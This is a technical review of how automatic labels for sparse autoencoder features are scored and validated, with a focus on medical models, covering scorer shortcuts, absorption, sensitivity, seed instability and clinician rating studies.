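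Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code and had to infer which version had run. The version matters for the first rule, which would score 0.880 if the non-firing texts had marks at random positions. Its lead over the language models on individual tests would then no longer be statistically clear. The rule that counts marks doesn't depend on their positions, so it is the stronger evidence of a flaw.

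The same kind of problem affects older simulation data from OpenAI, in which the five texts that activate each neuron most strongly come first. Predicting that a neuron fires throughout those five texts and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.227 with its real activity, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the labels. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, and GPT-4 couldn't have used it because it had no access to the order of the texts.

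It is less clear whether scorers use such cues. In the fuzzing tests, Chen found only 16 examples per scorer in which the middle token pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers mostly answered those correctly. But they tended to do better on features for which counting marks also worked well. This could mean that they used the count or that some features are easier.

To remove the position cue, Chen cut new texts at random points and tested a commercial model called Jev in simulation. Across 49 features, Jev's average correlation fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the new ones. The new texts were also longer and had a different mix of firing and non-firing examples, so the cue may account for only part of the fall. The ranking of the features stayed fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two sets, and Chen did not show that the cue had changed the ranking.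 The cue may therefore matter little to a team that uses scores only to compare labels from one program. A team that accepts every label above a fixed cutoff faces a larger risk, because a flawed test can raise all the scores.

One safeguard is to rerun the test with each feature given another feature's label. If the score barely changes, the scorer isn't relying on the label. Jev passed this check on the new texts, where its correlation dropped from 0.331 to 0.013 with the wrong labels. Chen also recommends reporting the best score that any rule can reach without the label, and giving non-firing texts the same pattern of marks as firing ones. The second recommendation follows from a mathematical argument, and Chen has not yet built a test that uses it.

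### Medical labels that only models have tested

Medical teams have used the same methods without asking clinicians to judge the labels. Bouzid and colleagues used GPT-4o both to label the features of MAIRA-2 and to score the labels. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, used Google's medical model MedGemma for both tasks on features of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used a larger version of MedGemma for two models that they applied to CT and MRI images. The shares of usable labels differ greatly, largely because the studies tested the labels in different ways.

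| Study | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bouzid and colleagues | Predict firing on up to 200 new samples | 288 of 16,384 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75 |
| Renzulli and colleagues | Predict firing on 60 images | 21 distinct labels reached about 70% accuracy or more, from 8,192 features |
| Wesp and colleagues | Pick the right label out of five for images that the labeler had seen | 83 and 70 right, out of 100 selected features from each model |

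Bouzid and colleagues give the most complete picture, because they labeled 99.5% of the dictionary and report the scores for all of it. About 46% of features had an F1 below 0.5, which the researchers treat as the level of guessing. That baseline is too low for vague labels. A scorer that answers "yes" to every input in a balanced test has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67, so a label that fits nearly any radiology report could score well above 0.5. Many labels were this vague. For example, 17 different features were labeled "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", though with an F1 of only 0.50. The researchers also found that a label was more likely to fit an input where its feature fired than the feature was to fire on an input that fit the label, a sign that labels tend to be too broad.

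Some of the failures may come from the method. The researchers gave GPT-4o only text because they doubted that it could read X-rays reliably, so it could not correctly name a feature that responds to something visible in the image but absent from the text. They also later found that they had reversed a setting in the SAE's training, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The 1.8% figure applies to one SAE and one labeler, and a better pipeline might produce a higher one.

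Even high-scoring labels often failed to predict a feature's effect. The researchers strengthened 67 features, most of which had high-scoring labels, while MAIRA-2 wrote reports, and GPT-4o judged how the reports changed. For the most successful feature, only 11% of the reports changed in the way the label predicted and in no other way. One feature had the label "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery" and an F1 of 0.86. Strengthening it almost never added such a notification, but it changed something else in more than half of the reports, in one case adding a collapsed lung to the report.

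Renzulli and colleagues had MedGemma label each feature from 15 images that activated it strongly and 15 that activated it moderately. MedGemma then tested its label on 30 images on which the feature fired and 30 on which it didn't. The best label, which describes severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, was right for 82% of the images. The weaker labels deserve some suspicion because a few may have scored well by luck. Tossing a coin for each of the 60 images would give about a 0.13% chance of getting at least 70% right. About 5,700 of the 8,192 features ever fire, so if the researchers tested all 5,700 this way, about eight labels would reach at least 70% by luck.

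The researchers also compared the SAE's 21 labels with two for MedCLIP's raw activity, but the shares are about the same, at 21 out of 5,700 for the SAE and two out of 512 dimensions for the raw activity. The SAE's real share may be higher because they removed duplicate labels from the list, and their full distribution of scores does favor the SAE. When they shuffled the labels among the features, fewer reached high accuracy, which suggests that MedGemma was using the labels at least some of the time.

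The test that Wesp and colleagues used is much easier to pass. They first selected the 100 features from each model whose strongest images had the most consistent anatomy. MedGemma wrote a label from five images per feature, along with information such as the type of scan and the body region. A separate run of MedGemma then saw the same five images and chose between the feature's own label and four from other features. Guessing would be right for 20 out of 100. If the alternatives describe a brain MRI and a scan of the pelvis, a vague label such as "CT of the chest" is enough to identify the right answer. The result shows that the labels describe those images better than unrelated labels do, but not that they predict when the feature fires on new images. The dataset also excludes diseased patients, so the study can't show whether the features capture any diagnosis.

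Having the same model write and test the labels can also hide differences from clinical usage. If MedGemma uses "pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs) for different cases than radiologists do, it will probably do so both when writing the label and when applying it, so the mistake won't lower the score. Renzulli and colleagues say that medical experts still need to validate the labels, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

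### Researchers who checked the labels

Kim and colleagues built DECODE to put people back into the process. For each of the 16,384 Gemma 2 features, the system shows examples, labels from three different language models, and three scores for each label. It also groups similar phrases from the labels, on the theory that a description is more reliable if several models produce it independently. For a professional term, such agreement is only weak evidence, because three models trained on the same textbooks could all give the same wrong diagnosis.

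Three interpretability researchers tried the system for about two hours each. They were experts in features like these, not practitioners of another field, so the study tests whether labels describe features but not whether they match professional concepts. The researchers sorted features into five categories: one for features with adequate labels, two for faults in the features themselves, and two for patterns the labelers had missed. Each researcher assigned between 85 and 106 features to a final category by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest.

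To evaluate these decisions, one of the system's developers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 separately categorized the 233 features that at least one researcher had sorted by hand. The developer then read Claude's reasons and settled the final answers, which became the reference. It reflects one person's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues don't treat it as ground truth. They scored the decisions against it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so that a category with 11 features counts as much as one with a hundred.

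| Decisions | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| By hand, for each researcher | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| By the classifier, for each researcher | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Both together, for each researcher | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| All three researchers combined | 0.62 |
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |

The classifier extended the researchers' judgments to thousands of features but lost most of their quality. The reference set probably exaggerates the loss, because the system had picked many of the features in it for being hard to classify. The totals for the whole dictionary still need caution, because although between 45% and 51% of features were placed in the category for adequate labels, the classifier made more than 99% of those assignments.

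Judging labels by the automatic scores alone was almost as accurate overall as using one researcher with the classifier, but it produced different errors. Of the features that fire on unrelated inputs, it identified only 10% and wrongly accepted the labels of 58%. The researchers, with the classifier, identified 67% to 87% of these features. Human inspection was therefore most useful for features with a plausible name but no coherent meaning, which would mislead practitioners most.

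The order in which people see the evidence may also affect their judgment. One researcher read the machine's descriptions before the examples. For a feature described as "missing", the researcher found few matching examples and rejected the labels, but later noticed that phrases such as "citation omitted" expressed the same idea and accepted the labels. The same thing happened with two other features. The other two researchers studied the examples first and had no such reversals. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to anchoring, the tendency to stick too closely to the first information one receives, though with only three people it could also be a difference between individuals.

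The design could reveal anchoring in only one direction. Only rejected labels went on to further inspection, where the researcher could notice a mistake. If reading "cardiogenic shock" first led someone to see cardiogenic shock in every example, the procedure would not have caught it. Kim and colleagues recommend that people examine the examples and form their own interpretation before they see the automatic labels.

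## Finding where a label and its feature come apart

A feature can fail to match its label by firing when the labeled concept is absent (a false positive, or stray firing) or by not firing when the concept is present (a false negative, or miss). For example, a feature labeled "cardiogenic shock" might fire on stable patients who take insulin, or not fire when a torn heart valve causes the shock.

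The two errors require different samples. To find stray firings, a team samples inputs on which the feature fires and asks someone who knows the concept whether the label fits each one. To find misses, it samples inputs that fit the label, chosen without looking at the feature, and checks whether the feature fires.

Small samples leave a lot of room for error in either test. If an expert reads 60 randomly chosen firings and finds no stray ones, about 5% of the feature's firings could still be stray.

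### One neuron with three meanings

The best-known case of stray firings predates SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For each neuron, they read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly in each of four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels.

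For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about what a song means. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences, including one about the Battle of Britain, began with a date. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking things out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who had seen only one of these collections could have confidently written a label that failed on the others.

Two annotators then looked for shared patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were top examples and which were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of top examples, compared with 4 of 29 random sets. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. They describe 25 annotated neurons, but their counts add up to 25 sets of top examples, so the average may come from fewer neurons.

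The annotators also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets from random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. There is no reason to expect the model to use such a direction. A clear theme in a direction's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the direction means something.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's activity, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together. A collection's top ten sentences in any direction come from one edge of its region, so they tend to share a topic, but that topic differs from one collection to the next.

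Some meanings hold across collections, but fewer than a single collection suggests. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in one of the Wikipedia sets, but for only about 7% in both.

An SAE is meant to separate meanings that a neuron mixes, so its features may suffer less from this problem. However, a labeler that sees examples from only one hospital can still make the same mistake. For example, if a feature responds to shock of any kind, its strongest examples will mostly be patients with failing hearts in a cardiac unit and patients who have lost blood in a trauma unit. The feature would get a different label in each unit, and each label would fit that unit's data. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets, and the safest way to do this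 is to label the feature separately on each one and compare the results.

### What weak firings add

Within a single dataset, the inputs that activate a feature weakly can also differ from those that activate it strongly, as they did for the Arabic script feature. The weak activations often include polysemantic residue, which consists of unrelated inputs that the SAE was supposed to assign to other features.

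*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) studies the attention layers of language models, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. One feature in these layers helps predict "board" by repetition. It fires when "black" appears in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, because "board" came next the last time. The researchers wrote a rule to detect this pattern and found that the feature's strong firings fit the rule closely, but some weak ones did not.

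They also looked for misses and found 68 in a million tokens. In all 68, the text fitted the rule but "board" was clearly the wrong prediction, often because the earlier text pointed more strongly to another word. The misses therefore came from an overly broad rule, not a fault in the feature. Calculating a miss rate would require the total number of tokens that fitted the rule, since 68 misses would be 68% of 100 such tokens but less than 1% of 10,000.

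Kissane and colleagues expect mundane explanations for the weak stray firings. People often defend features like this one by arguing that strong activations matter most, and the design of an SAE partly supports that argument. A weak firing adds little to the rebuilt vector and matters even less to the training loss, because the loss squares the error.

How well the defense holds depends on how someone uses the feature. This claim is based on reasoning, not an experimental result. In an invented example, a feature fires at strength 5 on 40 patients in cardiogenic shock and at strength 0.5 on 600 other patients.

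| Measure | Cardiogenic shock | Other patients | Share that fits the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firings | 40 | 600 | 6% |
| Total activation | 200 | 300 | 40% |
| Total squared activation | 1,000 | 150 | 87% |

The last row roughly measures how much worse the SAE would rebuild the model's activity without the feature, and by that standard the label is good. But if an alarm sounded whenever the feature was above zero, 94% of the alarms would be false. The weak firings could also matter inside the model, because a later layer may add up many small contributions that point the same way.

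A higher threshold would remove all 600 stray firings in this example. With a real feature, it might also miss patients whose shock is mild or just beginning, for whom a warning would be most useful. An expert should therefore judge a sample from each band of activation, without seeing the activations. The team can then report the results for each band, and weight them by the number of firings in each band to get an overall rate.

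### Coherent within a category

Sainsbury and colleagues tested the coherence of features on hospital records, using categories much broader than a clinician's concepts, such as laboratory tests, medications and diagnoses. At layer 6 of their model, on outpatient records, 92.2% of features drew more than half of their activations from one category. About 62% drew more than four-fifths from one category, but only 4.4% drew all of them from one. The average feature fired on about 30 types of entry.

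The researchers warn that this is a weaker property than monosemanticity. A feature that fired on potassium, hemoglobin and bilirubin results would count as perfectly coherent because all three are laboratory tests, even though no single diagnosis or treatment links them. The 92.2% is also hard to interpret without a baseline, because if laboratory results made up 60% of all entries, a feature that fired at random would count as coherent too.

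One of Sainsbury and colleagues' examples, a feature from intensive care records, is named "Elevated troponin with leukocytosis" (a marker of heart damage together with a high white blood cell count). High troponin results account for 30% of its activations. The feature also fires on electrolyte replacement, which the name omits. They chose this example because it was concentrated in one category, so a typical feature is probably harder to name.

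### Splitting and absorption

Misses often occur because an SAE has divided a concept among several features. In splitting, each feature covers a recognizable part of the concept. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature in Google's Gemma 2 that fires on words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Labeling either one "starts with L" would produce many misses, but a more exact label would fix this.

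To detect a concept that is split across features, they train a simple classifier on the best feature for the concept, then on the best two, and so on. If adding the second feature makes F1 jump, the two features probably share the concept. F1 jumped for L but not for N.

Absorption is harder to notice because the gaps seem arbitrary. Another feature in Gemma 2 fires on words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but doesn't fire on "short". A second feature fires on "short" and its variants, and its direction includes a small "starts with S" component. That component is about a fifth as large as in the first feature, but the second feature fires about five times as strongly on "short", so it adds roughly the same amount of "starts with S".

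The penalty on activation causes this. Suppose a model represents shock as a direction p and a failing heart as a perpendicular direction c, both of length one. A patient in septic shock has activity p, and a patient in cardiogenic shock has activity p + c. If an SAE learned one feature for each direction, cardiogenic shock would activate both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But if the second feature took the direction (p + c)/√2 instead, it could reconstruct the cardiogenic patient's activity at strength √2 with the first feature inactive, for a penalty of about 1.41λ.

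Training favors the second arrangement because it rebuilds the activity equally well with a smaller penalty. The "shock" feature then fires on septic shock but not on cardiogenic shock. Every firing fits the label, so reading the feature's top examples would not reveal that it misses cardiogenic shock. Training a TopK SAE also favors this arrangement, even without a penalty, because using one feature instead of two leaves room for another.

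Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss when one concept always implies another. They reproduced absorption by training an SAE with four dictionary entries on artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four features when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the SAE's entry for the more general feature stopped firing when both were present. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

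A model can represent a concept even when the feature labeled with that concept is inactive. When Chanin and colleagues ablated the "short" feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. The effect largely disappeared if they first removed the S component from that feature's direction. The model had therefore represented the first letter in a feature whose label didn't mention it. Likewise, a doctor who saw an inactive "shock" feature could be wrong to conclude that the model had overlooked the shock.

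The number of features allowed to fire at once also affects the balance of errors. In the first-letter tests, SAEs with fewer active features tended to have fewer stray firings but more misses. None of the SAEs matched a simple classifier trained on the model's raw activity.

Newer SAE designs have not eliminated absorption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) compared six types of SAE on images. Most of these types encourage features to form hierarchies, but absorption persisted, including a partial form in which a general feature still fires but more weakly when a specific one is strong. For example, a strong "tennis racket" feature might weaken the "tennis" feature. Some designs reduced how often general features failed to fire but still weakened them. The measurements relied on similarity between images instead of human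 judgment, so they are better evidence of inconsistent firing than of whether people would recognize the hierarchies.

Soft absorption is another reason to be careful with weak activations. A weak activation of a "shock" feature could be residue, or could come from a real case of shock whose details another feature encodes. Checking which other features activate on the same patient can help distinguish the two.

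### Missing near-copies of the examples

A feature can also fail to fire on inputs that closely resemble the ones it fires on. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 text snippets that activated a feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. The prompt included no label, so a poor label couldn't lower the score.

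They sampled 10,000 features from a Gemma 2 SAE with about a million features, and 2,061 of these met the conditions for the test. Most had high sensitivity. Automatic labels for 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9, but 82 of those features (6.1%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (1.7%) on at most a fifth. Label scores and sensitivity correlated at only 0.24.

The new texts might have been poor imitations, so the researchers had annotators compare texts with a feature's real examples without knowing where each text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated to the examples. At least one researcher was an annotator, but hiding the source of each text limits the bias this could cause.

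With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance. A feature that fires on 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. Chance is less likely to explain the 23 lowest scores. The researchers also excluded rare features and those that needed more context than a short snippet provides. Many clinical features are probably rare or need more context, so the 6.1% may not apply to them.

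Text that fits a label probably fails to activate the feature more often than these figures suggest. In early trials, adding automatic labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. Tian and colleagues think some of the labels were too general. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger SAEs, at 0.85–0.87 for those with a million features compared with 0.92–0.94 for those with about 65,000.

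### The same meaning in another form

A feature that responds reliably to one way of expressing a concept may miss another. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert one to the other without losing information, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their letters.

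Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3, a later Google model, and recorded which features were active on the last token. The test included a feature if it fired on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and if its Neuronpedia label described a meaning rather than a language or a type of symbol. Each pair of a feature and a sentence counted once. The table gives the share of pairs in which the feature did not fire on another version of the sentence.

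| Layer | Pairs | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,072 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 2,236 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 2,143 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 1,392 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the rate averages 30.1% for the two forms of Serbian, about four times the rate for reworded English. One feature labeled "diseases and conditions" fired on a sentence about infectious diseases in English, Russian and Serbian Cyrillic, but not in Serbian Latin. Nothing in the labels indicated where they would fail. A second labeler produced nearly the same difference between the alphabets, which suggests that the difference comes from the features.

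The comparison with English probably exaggerates the problem, because the method selected features that had already fired on the English sentence. Karne therefore treats the gaps between languages as upper limits. Reading only the last token could also affect this comparison, since languages order their words differently. Neither issue affects the comparison between the two alphabets, where misses at layer 53 were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic.

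Some of the misses were labeling errors of the other kind. Karne read 60 misses and judged that the label described the feature's top examples at least partly in 92% of cases, but that the labeled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the sentences the feature had missed. In the rest, the feature had fired on English and Russian sentences that its label didn't fit. For example, a feature labeled "historical events" had fired on a sentence about a photographer who died in a hospital. These percentages are rough because one person made the judgments, knowing which alphabet each miss came from.

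Removing 42% of the misses would be the wrong way to correct the 30.1%, because some of the sentences on which the features did fire would also lack the labeled concept, and the check didn't cover those. The rates are still useful, but they are best understood as measuring how consistently a feature responds to the same content.

The misses were most common in the forms that are probably rarest in the model's training data. The study included no clinical text, but a similar problem could affect hospital notes. A feature labeled "cardiogenic shock" based on one hospital's notes might not activate on notes from another hospital where doctors write "CS" or "pump failure", or use a different template. Misses would be most likely at small hospitals and in unusual specialties if their style was rare in the training data.

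A hospital could copy the design by changing the form of a record without changing its content. It could spell out abbreviations, reorder the sections of a note, or convert a lactate of 2 millimoles per liter to 18 milligrams per deciliter. A feature that stops firing after such a change depends on the form. Clinicians would have to rewrite the notes for style changes that software can't make exactly, and confirm that the meaning stayed the same.

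### A label belongs to one dictionary

A label check applies to one feature in one SAE, and that feature may not reappear if a team trains the SAE again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. They matched features one to one across each pair of SAEs and counted two matched features as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

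In a dictionary of about 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30% of features were shared. In a dictionary of about 33,000 from a much smaller model, 42% were shared, and even with nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Sainsbury and colleagues found an even lower share, 21%, for their hospital model.

SAEs trained with a penalty on activation were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries trained with such a penalty had found more than 90% of features shared. The overlap increased with longer training and decreased with larger dictionaries.

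A feature can have a good label and still have no close match in another SAE. The label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when its feature fired, but the feature's closest match in the second SAE had an unrelated label and a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example because the label score and the similarity differed so much, but they also found that many features unique to one SAE had high-scoring labels. On average, features that recurred in more SAEs had better label scores.

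Losing a feature may matter less than one would expect from these percentages. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild the model's activity and make predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. Groups of them can still describe a structure that recurs between runs, just as two maps can cover the same area with grid lines at different angles.

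A team with little expert time could therefore train a second SAE and start with the features that appear in both. But the team can't assume that an expert's verdict on one feature applies to its match. A cosine similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so two matching features could respond differently to borderline patients. After retraining, the team should run the new feature on the cases the experts have already judged.

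### Why no single mislabeling rate exists

The share of automatic labels that are wrong is hard to state because published studies count different things. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closest to attributing errors directly to the labels. The study trained language models to describe features and compared their descriptions with automatic labels. Poor automatic labels accounted for 43.5% of the apparent errors, while real mistakes by the trained models accounted for 27%.

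That figure is a share of the disagreements, not of all labels. Poor labels would account for about 4% of all labels if the two descriptions disagreed for 10% of features, and about 22% if they disagreed for half. The analysis would also miss any wrong label that the trained model repeated.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Features not confined to one broad category | 95.6% of features at layer 6, from a dictionary of 3,072 |
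| Kissane and colleagues | Tokens that fit a rule but don't activate one feature | 68 of 1 million tokens |
| Tian and colleagues | Features with high-scoring labels that fire on no more than half of similar texts | 82 of 1,347 features (6.1%) |
| Karne | Pairs in which the feature is silent in Serbian, averaged over both alphabets | 30.1% of 1,392 pairs at layer 53 |
| Karne | Missed sentences that don't contain the labeled concept | 42% of 60 misses |
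| *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* | Apparent errors caused by poor automatic labels | 43.5% of the errors examined |

These rates can't be averaged, because even a single label can have several very different error rates. The label in the earlier example fits 585 of 10,000 inputs, and its feature fires on 100, of which 90 fit the label. So 10% of the firings are stray, but the miss rate is 495 out of 585, or 85%. Both errors together affect 505 of the 10,000 inputs, or about 5%.

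Studies also differ in who or what decides whether a label fits, and in which features they include. Tian and colleagues excluded rare features, while Karne chose features that fired in two languages. The researchers who used DECODE sorted features by whether their labels were adequate. A practitioner who rejects a label may object to its clinical meaning even if it predicts well when the feature fires. An error rate is therefore useful only alongside the type of error, the number of cases and how they were chosen.

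### Errors, symptoms and tests

| Error | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits only one dataset | The strongest examples from another site suggest a different name | Label the feature separately on each dataset and compare |
| Polysemantic residue | The label fits strong firings but not weak ones | Have an expert judge samples from every band of activation |
| A category instead of a concept | The examples share a type of record but no clinical meaning | Ask an expert to name one concept that covers them, and compare the feature's concentration with chance |
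| Splitting | The feature covers one recognizable part of the concept | Add a second feature to a simple classifier and see whether F1 jumps |
| Absorption | The feature is silent on particular subtypes, while a more specific feature fires | List the features that fire on the misses, then ablate them |
| Soft absorption | The general feature weakens as a specific one grows stronger | Compare their activations on cases where both should fire |
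| Low sensitivity | The feature misses inputs that closely resemble its examples | Write or collect similar cases and count how many activate it |
| Dependence on form | The feature stops firing when the same content appears in another style | Compare paired versions of the same record |
| Dependence on the training run | A newly trained SAE has no similar feature | Match the two dictionaries and rerun the expert-judged cases |

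## Asking experts whether the labels are right

A language model can check whether a label predicts when a feature fires, but people who diagnose cardiogenic shock should judge whether "cardiogenic shock" is the right name for a feature. The simplest way is to show them the label and the evidence for it, then ask whether the label fits. Few teams have done this, and they asked their experts quite different questions.

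### Thirty labels from intensive care

Yeo and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the 479 features that were active in more than 1% of intensive care stays. Four clinicians then scored a stratified random sample of thirty labels on a five-point scale. The clinicians worked at specialist hospitals and each had at least ten years of experience.

| Score | Meaning | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Clinician 3 | Clinician 4 |
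|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Accurate and clinically meaningful | 17 | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| 4 | Mostly accurate | 6 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | Vaguely correct but imprecise | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | Related but misleading | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | Completely wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 4.17 | 4.07 | 4.20 | 4.40 |

The average scores are high, but the clinicians did not agree closely on which labels were good. Weighted kappa, which counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 across pairs of clinicians. Two clinicians' scores for the same label differed by 0.77 points on average, compared with about 0.97 if each clinician's scores had been shuffled randomly among the labels. One clinician's score therefore helped only a little in predicting another's.

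The clinicians could have rated carefully and still had low agreement if nearly all thirty labels were good, because the choice between a 4 and a 5 would then depend on small matters of taste. They could also have given high scores to any plausible label. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and including some labels known to be wrong would have helped to do so.

Six of the thirty labels got a 2 from at least one clinician. Because the sample is small, the share of all 479 labels that would get a 2 from at least one clinician could be anywhere from about 10% to 37%. The clinicians gave eight 2s in total, so at least four of the six labels got a 2 from only one clinician, and a majority vote would have rejected at most one label.

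A vote would therefore have hidden the most useful result. One common complaint, also made about "Cardiogenic Shock", was that the label named a cause the feature's variables could not establish. A single clinician who points this out may still be right when three colleagues are satisfied, and the team can check the claim against the list of variables. The other common complaint was that labels for features associated with survival described a reassuring course that some of the example patients had not followed.

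The published figures contain some errors, though none changes the overall result. The text reports that 16 labels scored at least 4 from "all three raters", but there were four raters. If that count leaves out clinician 4, who scored only three labels below 4, then between 13 and 16 labels scored at least 4 from all four. The text also gives the four labels with unanimous 5s as 20% of the sample, but four out of 30 is 13%. Finally, it swaps the averages of clinicians 1 and 3; the averages in the table above match the counts.

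### Seeing what the labeler saw

For each label, the clinicians saw the feature's three main variables, records from up to ten example patients, and the feature's odds ratio for death (the odds of dying when the feature is active, divided by the odds when it isn't). The labeler's prompt allowed up to twenty patients: ten who activated the feature most strongly, and ten for whom it mattered most to the prediction. Yeo and colleagues nevertheless describe the clinicians as having the same information as the labeler.

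Giving clinicians the same kind of evidence the labeler was given makes the comparison fair, because the label isn't judged against information the labeler lacked. But the clinicians can then judge only whether the label is a reasonable summary of those examples. If the feature behaves differently in other patients, both the labeler and the clinicians will miss it.

Showing the odds ratio to the labeler and the raters may also bias their judgments. Two of the features concern patients on ventilators. The one with an odds ratio of 4.85 is labeled "Mechanical Ventilation with Respiratory Failure", and the one with an odds ratio of 0.16 is labeled "Effective Mechanical Ventilation with Adequate Oxygenation". The records support the second label, since its example patients needed fairly little extra oxygen. However, a labeler given the information that most of the patients survived may choose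 a reassuring name, and a clinician who sees the odds ratio may find that name natural. The complaints about features associated with survival fit this explanation, though nobody has tested it. A team can avoid this problem by hiding outcomes from both the labeler and the raters.

Clinicians also can't judge some parts of a feature from the examples. The third variable behind "Sustained Hemodynamic Stability" is NT-proBNP, a marker of strain on the heart, but none of the example patients had a reading for it. The model may have inferred something about the heart from other measurements, or the variable may be irrelevant. A clinician can't tell which from the records, so a 5 for this label isn't evidence about whether it should mention the heart.

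For each of fifty patients, the same panel also compared two explanations of the model's predictions, both written by a language model. One drew on the most important features and their labels, and the other on the individual readings that a standard attribution method ranked highest. Most of the panel judged that the feature-based explanation better identified clinical concepts for 39 patients and that the other did for 4, with no majority for the remaining 7. But the four clinicians agreed with each other little more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.04).

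Yeo and colleagues attribute the low agreement partly to how often people declared a tie. On a separate question about faithfulness, one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs a tie and another called none. They also point out that when two clinicians both chose a side on the question about concepts, they agreed 68% of the time. But all four clinicians favored the feature-based explanations overall, and given how often each did so, chance alone would produce about 64% agreement. The panel therefore showed a clear general preference without giving clear verdicts on individual patients.

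Much of the preference may come from the labels' wording. When OpenAI's GPT-4o judged a version of the comparison, it preferred the feature-based explanations 33 to 15 with labels, but only 24 to 23 after the researchers removed the labels and their descriptions. When a language model wrote a new summary of the individual readings for each patient, GPT-4o preferred those explanations to the feature-based ones 39 to 11. These are a language model's preferences, but clinicians may also respond to a well-chosen professional term, whether or not it is correct.

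### Personality features and three psychologists

In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) asked experts about a feature's effect on a model's output. They looked for features related to the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) in an eight-billion-parameter language model. For each trait, they wrote 500 pairs of sentences that described the same situation but opposite reactions. They kept the features that fired much more often on one kind of reaction than on the other.

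To test a candidate feature, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model answered questions about how it would behave in various situations. A larger language model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, then judged whether the answers were coherent and showed a clear change in the trait. Three psychologists independently judged the same 723 candidates, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. Qwen accepted 286 features and the psychologists accepted 138, including 103 that Qwen also accepted.

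| | Psychologists accept | Psychologists reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Model rejects | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that the model found 103 of the psychologists' 138 features, or 75%. They conclude that language models are effective auxiliary tools, but that precision still requires human oversight. The table supports both conclusions, but the need for oversight is much more important, because the psychologists rejected nearly two out of three features that the model accepted. Precision was 103 out of 286, or 36%, and kappa between the model and the psychologists was about 0.31.

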